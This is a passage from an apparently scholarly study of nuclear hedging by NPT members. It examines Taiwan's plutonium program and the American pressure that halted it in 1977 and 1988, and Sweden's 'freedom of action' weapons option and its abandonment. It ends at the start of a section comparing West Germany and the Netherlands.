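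The military's nuclear branch, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada in 1969 and started it up in 1973. It was the same model as the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so this one would produce about 9 kilograms a year if it ran at full power 70 per cent of the time. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

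Taiwan acquired, or tried to acquire, the means for every step from uranium to bomb metal:

1. A fuel plant made uranium rods. It could produce twice as many as the reactor needed, which would have left a surplus for undeclared use.
2. The reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium. Plutonium best suited to weapons comes from fuel that operators remove early. Van Doren (1972), in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant*, noted that this was easier to do, and harder to detect, in a Canadian-type reactor than in an American one.
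3. A small reprocessing laboratory could separate the plutonium from the used fuel.
4. Another laboratory could turn the plutonium into metal.

The reprocessing laboratory limited how much plutonium Taiwan could separate. According to a 1973 State Department telegram, each year it would process two fuel elements from a small university reactor and yield 300 grams of plutonium. At that rate, collecting the roughly 6 kilograms needed for one bomb would take twenty years. The laboratory could train chemists, but an arsenal required a bigger plant, and from 1969 Taiwan tried to buy one in the United States, France, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.

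Taipei said it wanted a reliable fuel supply for its power stations. Van Doren, a lawyer at the US arms control agency, found no economic case for reprocessing. The first power reactor would have no used fuel available until 1978, and then only a third of a core. Taiwan also had no factory that could turn the recovered plutonium into fuel for power reactors.

In November 1972, American intelligence analysts concluded in a special estimate that Taiwan intended to develop the capability to "fabricate and test a nuclear device". They doubted that Taiwan would go on to test or stockpile weapons, since a bomb might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington. They expected Taipei to "keep its weapons option open" (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*), which scholars decades later came to call nuclear hedging.

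### A treaty member without a treaty inspection agreement

Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971. The IAEA's Board of Governors would not approve any further agreement with Taipei after that, so Taiwan could not conclude the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires.

Inspectors kept working under older arrangements. An agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA covered American-supplied reactors and fuel, and Washington could inspect them itself if the IAEA had to withdraw. Taiwan had placed the Canadian reactor under IAEA inspection by a separate agreement, but Canada, which now recognised Beijing, had no right to inspect it. Van Doren warned that this reactor, the one best suited to making bomb material, could end up with no inspectors.

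Experts still disagree about whether Taiwan is a party to the NPT. One publication of the NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, says that Taiwan ceased to be a party after losing its seat. Another NTI page says that it cannot join independently but adheres to the treaty unilaterally. Washington wanted a firmer commitment, and when it renegotiated its nuclear agreement with Taipei in 1978, the draft included a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT. The United States also regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the 1963 test ban treaty, according to a note in UNODA's *Treaties Database*.

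The practical result matters more for hedging than the legal one. The United States became Taiwan's main nuclear supplier, its protector and, increasingly, its chief inspector, which gave Washington more control than South Korea ever allowed it.

### Four promises in five years

The first threat came in January 1973, when the Taiwanese were negotiating with a West German firm, Uhde, for a reprocessing plant. Their officials called the plant small, but American officials had heard that it could handle 50 tons of fuel a year. The American ambassador told Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that going ahead could jeopardise Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. Shen announced on 8 February that Taiwan would not buy the plant. The day before, the American embassy in Bonn had reported that Uhde had pulled out under pressure from the West German government, so it is unclear whether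 Taiwan gave up the plant because of the threat or because it had lost its supplier.

An American study team visited that November and warned that any ambiguity would put nuclear cooperation at risk. It had picked up hints that some Taiwanese officials saw a reprocessing plant as a way to keep a military option open. Over the next five years the Americans kept returning with new evidence and broader demands.

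| Date | What Washington demanded | What Taipei promised | What Washington found next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | No ambiguity about military purposes | It had "definitely dropped" a reprocessing plant | Talks with European suppliers by mid-1976 |
| September 1976 | No reprocessing on Taiwan | No activities "relating to reprocessing" | Contact with a Dutch reprocessing firm by January 1977 |
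| March–April 1977 | An end to all work leading to weapons material, suspension of the reactor, transfer of plutonium to the United States | Acceptance of the American terms | Research related to laser enrichment by July 1978 |
| September 1978 | No enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production work anywhere | No such research, and "no intention whatsoever" to develop a nuclear device | A new reprocessing facility in 1988 |

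The 1977 demands followed two inspections. An American team concluded that much of INER's work had more to do with explosives research than with electricity. Separately, someone, probably an IAEA inspector, reported finding an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Used fuel could have left through it unseen, though inspectors had found no evidence that any had.

Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, the late president's son, gave in. INER cancelled the Dutch deal and closed its reprocessing laboratory, and the reactor stopped. Only a few people at the institute knew why, and the rest heard that it was down for routine maintenance.

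The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) set the terms for restarting the reactor that December. Taiwan had to ship all the used fuel, at its own expense, to a site chosen by the United States. Until then, the pond could hold no more than a quarter of a reactor core, and the IAEA would seal the rest in dry storage. INER could not chemically analyse used fuel until both governments had agreed on how to distinguish analysis from reprocessing. The reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years and was then to switch, if practicable, to fuel enriched to about 20 per cent, which would yield far less plutonium. Under the 1977 agreement, the United States had unlimited access to every nuclear facility in Taiwan.

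The United States made its most explicit threat over Taiwan's laser work. In a September 1978 letter to Chiang, by then president, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned that the work had raised doubts about whether Washington could support an export licence for Taiwan's fifth and sixth power reactors. He added that another such case would have "drastic" consequences, and that the United States would have to consider ending all nuclear exports. The State Department's *Follow-Up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) reproduces the letter.

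The same letter accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement, because its scientists might not have known that the agreement covered lasers. But Taiwan had still not converted its laboratory for making plutonium metal, fifteen months after agreeing to do so. American inspectors also suspected that the Chungshan Institute had a secret enrichment program, and the institute's director had not wanted them to visit.

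### Chang Hsien-yi and the closure of 1988

Taiwan returned to the plutonium route in the 1980s. By the middle of the decade, it aimed to be able to build a weapon within three to six months of deciding to, according to Albright and Stricker's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. A summary with the same title from their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security, describes computer simulations, high-explosive tests and "cold" tests, which try out a weapon design without a nuclear explosion. It also identifies a secret reprocessing plant under construction. Lo and Chung, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, report a plan to carry miniature warheads inside the spare fuel tanks of fighter jets.

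The last detail comes from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant. In January 1988 Chang and his family left for what looked like a holiday and never returned. He later told Focus Taiwan that he had acted because he feared that ambitious politicians might use the weapons. A defector has an interest in describing the program as dangerous, so the warhead plan needs evidence beyond his account.

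American records support the main point, that the work had resumed. Soon after Chang left, American officials visited INER and discovered a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Nobody had separated plutonium there yet, but the cell violated the earlier agreements. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. Washington also had Lee Teng-hui, who became president after Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, sign another pledge not to do weapons research.

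This happened quickly. A list of declassified State Department files published by ISCAP (2014), the American panel that hears appeals over classified records, shows that officials were discussing safeguards for the reactor's decommissioning by 21 March and writing about a shipment of its heavy water by May. The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports that Taiwan handed over the heavy water and that American concerns had faded by the end of the year. Without heavy water, the reactor could not run on natural uranium.

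The same list shows that American officials were still writing in December 1987 about how to help convert the reactor, although in 1977 Washington had allowed it two years on natural uranium, with extensions by agreement. The reactor had apparently remained a good source of plutonium for a decade after Taiwan's strictest promise, which may help explain what had gone wrong before.

### Why the work resumed

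Taiwan resumed weapons-related work after several coerced halts. It might have done so because it resented the coercion, because it feared China, or because inspectors were unlikely to notice.

Taiwan's resentment of American pressure is well documented, but it cannot explain a program that began in the 1960s, when the State Department was content to leave it to IAEA inspectors. Chiang complained in 1978 that Washington was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and the American ambassador had never seen him so annoyed. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019) still accused the United States of using its power to strip the island of strategic capabilities. Yet Chiang also repeatedly invited American scientists to work in Taiwan's nuclear laboratories at his government's expense. He may have been bluffing, but the offer would have been quite risky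 if he was intent on defying Washington.

The loss of American recognition offers a partial test of the second explanation. On 15 December 1978, three months after Vance's letter, President Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing. The Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment* records that American forces were to leave Taiwan by the end of April 1979 and that the defence treaty would end by 1 January 1980. If fear of being left alone with China drove the program, Taiwan's interest in the bomb should have risen then, even without a new American demand.

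The break with Washington did renew Taiwanese interest in nuclear weapons, at least in talk. At a defence symposium around the turn of the year, a senior official argued for nuclear weapons and said, "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others strongly disagreed. Yet American inspectors who came in May 1979 found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no suspicious research. The known revival of weapons work came some years later, which weakens the case for fear as an immediate trigger, though a government that had just lost its defence treaty had good reason not to quarrel with its only major arms supplier. The Taiwanese had also expected the break since President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, so some of the reaction probably came before it.

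Taiwan's target time for building a weapon is better evidence of fear than the timing of its program. Taiwan's military believed it could hold out for no more than three to six months after a Chinese attack began, the Institute for Science and International Security reports. Albright and Stricker write that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a weapon in the same three to six months. The match may be a coincidence, but it looks as though planners designed the option for a war in which no one came to help.

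Weak verification gave Taiwan the opportunity to hedge. The 1978 team could not rule out similar work elsewhere. In the 1980s Washington had the right to enter any nuclear facility, but that right was of limited use at a site it did not know about, and it took an informant inside the program to settle the matter.

These explanations also overlap, because America's opening to Beijing caused both the pressure and much of the fear. Washington tolerated Taiwan's weapons research in 1967 but opposed it in 1972, mainly because a Taiwanese bomb would by then have spoiled relations with China. In the same years, Washington started to reduce its forces on the island. That hedging continued as American pressure grew doesn't show that one caused the other, since the change in China policy was at least partly behind both.

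Scholars disagree about how much the threats achieved. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller treats sanctions as an effective American tool, with Taiwan as one of his cases. Saunders, Coe and colleagues, who review the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), are largely persuaded. One of them, Julia Macdonald, praises its archival evidence on Taiwan but adds that suppliers were tightening their export rules at the same time, which makes the effect of American policy hard to isolate. Lanoszka objects that both Taiwan and South Korea relapsed after Washington had punished them. He also asks why a threat of abandonment would stop an ally from wanting the bomb, when it wanted one because it feared abandonment.

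In Taiwan's case, Washington mostly avoided that trap by threatening to cut off reactors and fuel rather than military protection. The threats worked on activities the Americans could see, and INER stopped its reactor and cancelled its Dutch contract in 1977. But they did not remove the motive for seeking weapons, and Taiwan later resumed the work in places that were harder to monitor.

### The record since 1988

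Since the closure, Taiwan has had no known enrichment or reprocessing plant and no known secret weapons work. Fear of China has apparently not been enough to restart the program, even though Beijing fired missiles into the waters around the island in 1995 and 1996 and its forces have grown enormously since.

The main change in 1988 was to Taiwan's means of building a bomb. It lost its only good source of weapons plutonium, the heavy water that the reactor ran on, and any confidence that it could keep a program secret. In 1977, by contrast, Washington had let the reactor restart. Taiwan also became a democracy in the decade after 1988, and the soldiers who had run the program lost much of their power. Nobody can fully separate these causes. China's threat to take the island by force if it built nuclear weapons also gave Taiwan reason for caution, since the most dangerous period would come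 just before the first bomb was ready.

The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants, and in 2014 Taipei renewed its nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington. The agreement commits Taiwan to forgo all enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea refused such a ban in its agreement a year later.

In May 2025 Taiwan shut down its last power reactor, at Maanshan. In a referendum that August, a clear majority of voters backed restarting it, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. A restart would matter more for electricity than for weapons, because the reactors ran on imported fuel and the used fuel still on the island already holds decades' worth of plutonium. Van Doren calculated in 1972 that the first four power reactors alone would make enough plutonium for more than fifty weapons a year, though of inferior quality. Taiwan has no plant to extract the plutonium,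 and a government that wanted a civilian cover for a weapons option would hardly have closed its whole nuclear industry.

Taiwan shows little sign of a weapons debate like South Korea's. Liao (2016) reported in *The position of Taiwan's military not to develop nuclear weapons stays* that the military still opposed developing them. Hunter draws the same contrast with South Korea in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons* and sees no indication that Taiwan will change course.

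### Taiwan on the two scales

| Pressure scale | Treaty entry, 1968–70 | Halts of 1976–78 | Closure of 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | None found | Loss of nuclear exports, explicit by 1978 | The 1978 warning about exports still applied |
| Who made it | No one | The United States | The United States |
| Conduct afterwards | Signed on the first day | Reactor suspended, Dutch deal cancelled, but sensitive work later resumed | Reactor closed for good, heavy water removed |
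| Result | Low-pressure | Coerced, with relapses | Coerced, and lasting |

| Hedging scale, after entry | 1970 to 1988 | Since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Strong: a small laboratory, repeated attempts to buy a larger plant, a secret one under construction | Absent |
| 2. Secret or undeclared work | Strong: the reprocessing plant and weapon design | None known |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Strong: the 1973 hints, the 1979 symposium | Absent or very weak |
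| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Partial: wide American access, but under pressure | Partial: a complete ban on enrichment and reprocessing, in an agreement with the state that had imposed the earlier limits |

Taiwan hedged for most of its first eighteen years as a treaty member, both before and after Washington threatened it. By the mid-1980s it was seeking what Levite and Dalton would call threshold status. If an activity's purpose determines whether it counts as "manufacture", Taiwan's work on warhead design also makes it hard to argue that it was keeping its treaty promise not to manufacture a weapon. The low scores since 1988 are well supported for facilities, which Washington had removed, but less so for intentions.

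## Sweden's weapons option and how it was given up

For about twenty years Sweden prepared to build nuclear weapons in case its parliament decided to, but it gave up the option before the NPT existed. In 1966 the government refused to pay for the next stage of preparation. Sweden signed the treaty on 19 August 1968 and ratified it on 9 January 1970. No known document records an American threat to make Sweden give up the option or join the treaty.

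Most of the evidence comes from the historian Thomas Jonter, whom the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate asked to search the archives. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) covers the National Defence Research Institute (FOA), and *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (Jonter 2002) covers AB Atomenergi, the mostly state-owned company that developed civilian nuclear power. The inspectorate wanted to show the IAEA that all weapons research had ended, so it had an interest in Jonter reaching that conclusion, and some documents were still secret. But Jonter worked from the two organisations' own files and contradicted the government's earlier account on one important point.

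### Plutonium from civilian reactors

Eleven days after Hiroshima, Sweden's supreme commander asked FOA for a report on the atomic bomb. That December Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and take the plutonium as a by-product. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make bombs and getting civilian nuclear energy as a by-product.

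Under a 1949 agreement, FOA handled the military research, including the design of a bomb, while AB Atomenergi worked on uranium and reactors and was later to provide a reprocessing plant. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium but could not then buy enriched uranium abroad, so the company chose heavy-water reactors, which do not need it. FOA wanted weapons-grade plutonium with no more than 2 per cent of the unwanted isotope plutonium-240, so the operators would have to change the fuel often.

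Sweden's first reactor started up in 1954 in a rock cavern under Stockholm. A larger one at Ågesta began heating a Stockholm suburb in 1963. A military working party had calculated in 1961 that Ågesta could produce 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two bombs, if the operators changed its fuel twice as often as usual. They would also have had to replace its American heavy water, which Sweden had agreed not to use for weapons.

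AB Atomenergi finished a pilot study in April 1962 for a reprocessing plant at Sannäs, on the west coast. The plant would have separated 270 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 27 to 30 bombs at the working party's figure of 9 to 10 kilograms each. The company bought land for the plant but never built it.

### Five studies and the date of latency

FOA reported five times on what building a Swedish bomb would require. The figures for 1965 come from a memorandum prepared for that year's defence plan.

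| Study | Plan | Timing | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Graphite reactor, 5 to 10 bombs a year | Eight years, probably longer | 450 million kronor |
| 1953 | Two heavy-water reactors, 3 to 5 bombs a year | Reactors ready in 1960 and 1963 | 378 million kronor, then 41 million a year |
| 1955 | Heavy-water reactors, 5 bombs a year, each weighing about 100 kg | Eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer | 350 million kronor, then 45 million a year |
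| 1957 | 40 or 80 kg of plutonium a year | First 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 | Up to 387 staff |
| 1965 | A reactor for weapons plutonium only, 100 tactical weapons | Five and a half years from decision to production | 1,950 million kronor, including aircraft or missiles |

Jonter concludes from the 1955 study that Sweden reached latent capacity that year, two years earlier than scholars had thought. This conclusion uses the political scientist Stephen Meyer's definition, under which a state has latent capacity once it could start a program producing at least one bomb a year for several years. Meyer had put the date at 1957, relying on a dissertation based on open sources. The archives show that by 1955 Sweden had a working reactor, a uranium project and chemists who had isolated small amounts of plutonium.

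The earlier date depends on giving more weight to knowledge than to factories. The 1955 study estimated that the first bomb would take at least six years even at full speed, which would put Sweden in Meyer's slowest class, among states with no nuclear infrastructure. Jonter replies that Swedish scientists could probably have done it faster if parliament had given the order. That is plausible but impossible to check, and the plans did slip. By 1962, the first bomb was not expected until 1972.

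Estimates for the mid-1960s range even more widely. Jonter's 2001 report says Sweden could have produced a first bomb within two years, while Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, says "within a few years". The defence planners' own figure was five and a half years, but they were counting the time to regular production, which takes longer than building one crude device. Still, two years looks optimistic, because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and, when planners checked in the early 1960s, had only half as much heavy water free of foreign inspection as it needed.

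### The compromise of 1958

The public debate began in 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, called for Swedish nuclear weapons to deter or defeat an invasion. Prime Minister Tage Erlander favoured them too, but his Social Democratic Party was split. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Erlander persuaded the party's board in February 1956 to put off the decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out of the meeting.

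FOA finished two research programs in July 1958, one for each way parliament might vote.

| | Device program | Protection program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build a nuclear weapon | Learn how to defend against one |
| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965, if parliament decided by July 1959 | Some, but not necessarily weapons-grade |
| Result | Prototype in 1966 | Advice on tactics, equipment and fortifications |
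| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Cost | About 120 million kronor, 1959 to 1965 | About 100 million kronor |

The defensive program would have employed almost three-quarters as many people as the bomb program and cost five-sixths as much. FOA's scientists could justify some of this overlap because they had to understand how a bomb works to predict the effects of an enemy's bomb. But because of the overlap, parliament could also reject the bomb and still pay for much of the knowledge needed to build it.

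Parliament chose research on protection against atomic weapons. The government's bill ruled out "research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" unless parliament voted for it separately. The government also promised to preserve Sweden's "freedom of action", so that the country would lose little time if it later decided to build the weapons.

These two promises were hard to reconcile. To be able to decide quickly, the government needed to know what a bomb would cost and how to build it, but FOA could not find that out without work that the bill appeared to forbid. A Social Democratic committee acknowledged this conflict in December 1959. It recommended broader protection research, because nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design, but still ruled out work aimed directly at manufacture.

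The government then refused FOA 5.6 million kronor for research on bomb design, and in a directive of May 1960 it banned research meant to produce technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. It repeated the ban the following year but issued no such directive from the 1962/63 budget year onward, and there is no record of why. Jonter suspects that ministers wanted the information but did not want to ask parliament for permission, which it would probably have refused.

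Parliament had voted for a policy of freedom of action, which was a form of nuclear hedging. A study group working for the supreme commander made the strategy explicit in February 1962. It recommended that Sweden make all the preparations for a hundred tactical weapons but postpone the final decision until it could add them to its forces relatively quickly. If an international ban came first, the group recommended that Sweden stop the preparations and destroy its plants.

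### Larsson, Forssberg and the limits of protection research

In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson published a series in the magazine *Ny Teknik* alleging that a small group of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament. Larsson wrote that they had continued plutonium production, bomb design and the manufacture of components, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon.

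The government responded by appointing Olof Forssberg, the head of the defence ministry's legal secretariat, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's secret files and rejected almost everything Larsson had written. His 1987 report concluded that parliament had never banned all work that might help in building a bomb, that FOA had obeyed the government throughout, and that the government had kept parliament informed. He conceded that preserving Sweden's freedom to make nuclear weapons had been "an important secondary motive" until 1968.

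Jonter agrees with Forssberg that the 1958 vote left room for some preparation. Members of parliament could also have learned more, since their defence committee had access to the secret papers, but most never looked. Larsson's figure of six months is far too short for a country that still had to build a reprocessing plant.

But Jonter finds that FOA exceeded its limits at least a couple of times between 1958 and 1962. The clearest case began in September 1959, when FOA asked AB Atomenergi how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium and what it would cost. The company replied in 1960 with a series of reports that included precise figures for a plutonium factory. By the time the last report arrived, the government's directive had banned that kind of work. FOA was also closely involved in the supreme commander's 1962 study, which compared the costs of whole arsenals.

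FOA's defenders could say it was only passing on requests from the supreme commander, whom the directive did not bind. Jonter grants this but asks what purpose the limits served if anyone could avoid them by changing the name of the client. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, was deeply involved in defence planning and must have known about this. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped declassify the files, disagreed with Jonter's analysis of protection research.

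It is still disputed whether FOA broke domestic rules, but all three accounts agree that it studied how to build a bomb, which is what matters for the hedging scale.

### Why Sweden gave up the option

The military had asked for a more concrete kind of freedom of action, with detailed project planning and design work, and FOA requested 6 million kronor for supporting research. In the 1966 budget, the government granted 3 million and ruled out the proposed direction. Jonter dates the end of the weapons plans to this refusal. The 1968 defence bill then declared that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest.

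The sum was tiny compared with the cost of an arsenal, so saving money that year can't have been the main reason for the refusal. By then public opinion had turned. In 1957, according to Jonter, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965 only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were against. Thorsson's federation, churches, trade unions and a network of well-known writers and academics had campaigned against the bomb. Erlander had also changed his mind, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

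The armed forces also lost enthusiasm. According to the 1962 study, a hundred weapons would cost about 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years and require no significant cuts elsewhere. But the army and navy feared that most of the money would go to the air force, and the air force wanted to protect funding for its expensive new fighter. In 1965 the supreme commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds.

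Meanwhile, cheap American fuel was making Ljunggren's plan unworkable. The United States cut its uranium prices sharply at the end of the 1950s, and an official Swedish investigation found in 1959 that domestic uranium would cost 70 per cent more than imports. Swedish industry wanted light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium, which came with inspections and a ban on military use. In 1965 the planners decided to use enriched uranium even in Marviken, the heavy-water reactor from which the military had hoped to get plutonium. Marviken's heavy water was also American, and 164 of AB Atomenergi's 202 tonnes of heavy water were under American inspection by 1968.

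Jan Rydberg, a chemist who had worked on FOA's plutonium studies, asked Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether Washington had cut the price to stop a Swedish bomb. In the conversation, recorded in January 1963, Seaborg denied any political motive. He then asked whether Sweden was planning nuclear weapons and said that the United States would take an extremely negative view of them. Jonter left the question of motive open in 2001, but the 2019 article states that the United States lowered the price to limit proliferation.

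Fuel prices can explain only part of why Sweden gave up the weapons option. AB Atomenergi had already advised in January 1958 that a separate military reactor would be cheaper and simpler than a dual-purpose one, and later studies agreed. With a dual-purpose program, the government could have pursued the bomb discreetly, in a peaceful setting and on a shared budget. After American fuel prices ended that option, the government could still have afforded an openly military reactor, but opposition from most voters and much of its own party prevented it from building one.

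American protection is the least certain of the proposed causes. Sweden was neutral and had no security guarantee. A 1960 US National Security Council document said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but thinks that Swedish commanders sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that Sweden was under the American nuclear umbrella. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, an analysis from the Warsaw think tank OSW, states that Stockholm secretly received American assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear ones. It cites no document for this, so Jonter's account is safer to rely on. A belief in American protection might explain why officers and conservatives gave up the bomb with little resistance, but it does less to explain the Social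 Democrats' decision, since they had their own reasons.

### How far "voluntary" is accurate

Sweden's 1966 decision was fairly voluntary, since ministers made it after twelve years of open argument and could have chosen otherwise, but the conditions under which they chose were less free. From 1960 the United States had a firm policy of opposing a Swedish bomb, and Sweden depended on the Americans for missiles and reactor fuel. Swedish planners worried about American reactions before anyone threatened them. They considered starting the Marviken reactor on American fuel and switching to Swedish uranium later, but they noted that the switch would be hard to hide and feared for their nuclear cooperation with Washington.

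Sweden's restraint counts as low-pressure because the United States offered Sweden something cheap with a condition attached, and Sweden could refuse it and be no worse off than before. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, received specific threats.

### What remained after signature

FOA continued joint plutonium research with AB Atomenergi until July 1972, more than two years after Sweden ratified the treaty. Jonter describes this work as mainly pure protection research, but that label had covered design studies ten years earlier, so it is weak evidence by itself of what the work involved.

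The dismantling is better evidence. From 1968 FOA moved staff and equipment out of nuclear weapons work and into materials research. The share of FOA's budget going to the department responsible for protection research fell from 22 to 15 per cent in about three years. According to FOA's annual report for 1971/72, the plutonium laboratory at Ursvik, near Stockholm, had shut down completely, and radiation inspectors had checked the decontaminated rooms. All but a few grams of FOA's remaining research plutonium went to AB Atomenergi in December 1972.

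FOA's registers show what else it held after signature:

| Material | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 g | Sent to Uppsala University in 1986 |
| Uranium enriched to about 93 per cent | 81 g, acquired in 1971 | Removed in 1972 |
| Natural uranium | 20 kg | Removed in 1986 |
| Depleted uranium | 110 kg, acquired in 1971 | In use until 1985 |
| Heavy water | 7 kg | Poured down the drain |

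The highly enriched uranium is the most surprising entry, because FOA acquired it a year after Sweden ratified the treaty. It was about one three-hundredth of the amount needed for an implosion bomb. FOA recorded it, whereas South Korea's scientists hid the far smaller amount they handled.

The civilian program had much more plutonium. In 1969 AB Atomenergi borrowed 8 kilograms from Britain for a short series of reactor experiments. That year a plant at Mol, in Belgium, also reprocessed fuel from Sweden's Ågesta reactor, and the plutonium was stored at the Studsvik research centre for about four decades. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Sweden to export plutonium to the United States* (2012), Sweden licensed the export of this plutonium and some older material to the United States in February 2012, a total of 3.3 kilograms of plutonium and about 9 kilograms of natural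 and depleted uranium. The Local's *Sweden secretly shipped plutonium to US* (2012) quotes Foreign Minister Carl Bildt as saying that Sweden had obtained small amounts of the plutonium early on from the United States and Britain for nuclear weapons research.

This plutonium is unlikely to have been a concealed reserve, since Sweden kept so little and later gave it away. It was about half of the 6 kilograms that FOA's 1955 study had allowed for a single bomb. According to the Panel, it had also been under IAEA and European inspection since the 1970s. The White House's *Plutonium Removal from Sweden* (2012) describes it as the first plutonium that the United States took back under its program for securing nuclear material abroad.

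Sweden also lost most of its means of making more plutonium. It never started the Marviken reactor, sent the reactor's heavy water to Canada in 1970, and closed the Ågesta reactor in 1974. These losses suggest that the Wohlstetter team's 1977 estimate, which put Sweden about a year from a bomb, overstated how close it was.

Two facts complicate this clean record. First, the IAEA's full inspection system began operating in Sweden only in 1975, five years after Sweden ratified the treaty. American inspectors had been checking imported American material, but the evidence that Sweden did no secret work in those years comes mainly from its own archives. Second, in 1976 a parliamentary inquiry proposed immediate studies for a reprocessing plant that could handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year by the early 1990s. Used power-reactor fuel is a little under 1 per cent plutonium, so such a plant could have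 separated several tonnes a year. Sweden was then planning a large expansion of nuclear power, which is a credible civilian reason for the plant, and it dropped the idea.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and so came under the American nuclear guarantee that it had lacked in the 1960s. In October 2025 its fighters first joined an exercise in which conventional aircraft escort NATO's nuclear bombers. Doubts about American reliability then revived debate about nuclear weapons. On 10 January 2026 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article arguing that Swedes must discuss a bomb of their own. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed later that month that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection. In February the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime.

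In a January 2026 survey by the polling firm Novus, reported by OSW, 68 per cent opposed a Swedish bomb and 17 per cent supported one, almost exactly the same as in 1965. These figures suggest that Wennstrom, a commentator writing in *The Spectator* who wants to revive the program of the 1960s, is wrong to believe that more and more of Sweden is coming round to his view. Opinion was more divided on stationing American nuclear weapons in Sweden, with 55 per cent against and 41 per cent in favour.

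Neighbouring Denmark has gone further. *Det er »meget opsigtsvækkende«* (Vibjerg, 2026) reports that the Danish government began cooperating with France on nuclear deterrence in March 2026, and that many Danes now accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil even in peacetime. The argument continues in Sweden, where SIPRI and two other organisations held an event in parliament on nuclear deterrence in November (SIPRI, 2026).

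The Swedish government has been seeking protection from allies, which is an alternative to hedging. Sweden has nuclear power stations and a factory that assembles reactor fuel, but it cannot enrich uranium. A plan to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant without a convincing commercial reason would be a stronger sign of hedging than newspaper articles.

### Sweden on the two scales

| Pressure scale | Treaty entry and end of the weapons plans |
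|---|---|
| Specific threat | None found |
| Who applied pressure | The United States, through general opposition and conditions on cheap fuel |
| Conduct afterwards | Plans dropped in 1966, treaty signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970 |
| Result | Low-pressure |

| Hedging scale | Before entry, 1954 to 1968 | After entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Strong: detailed plans and land for a reprocessing plant | Partial in the 1970s, when an inquiry proposed a commercial plant; absent since |
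| 2. Secret or undeclared work | Partial: design studies beyond the limits set at home, but no treaty duty to declare them | None known |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Strong: "freedom of action" was official policy | Absent in government; some public advocacy in 2026 |
| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Not applicable | Strong: a published history of the weapons work, wider inspection rights, plutonium given up |

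Sweden hedged openly for about a decade before it joined the treaty and hardly at all afterwards. Gentle treatment by the United States cannot explain that change, because most of it came before entry. Sweden signed after it had lost interest in the bomb, whereas South Korea's President Park ratified while he was still trying to build one. A simple comparison of the two countries after entry would therefore show a large difference in hedging even if the Canadian threat had had no effect on South Korea.

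## West Germany and the Netherlands, two paths to one enrichment company

West Germany and the Netherlands allow a closer comparison than South Korea and Sweden because they are much more alike. Both belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their soil. Both ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, and both are partners in Urenco, a company that enriches uranium on each side of their border. Some scholars argue that the United States coerced West Germany into the treaty, but hardly anyone says that about the Netherlands.

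### West Germany's search for a nuclear role

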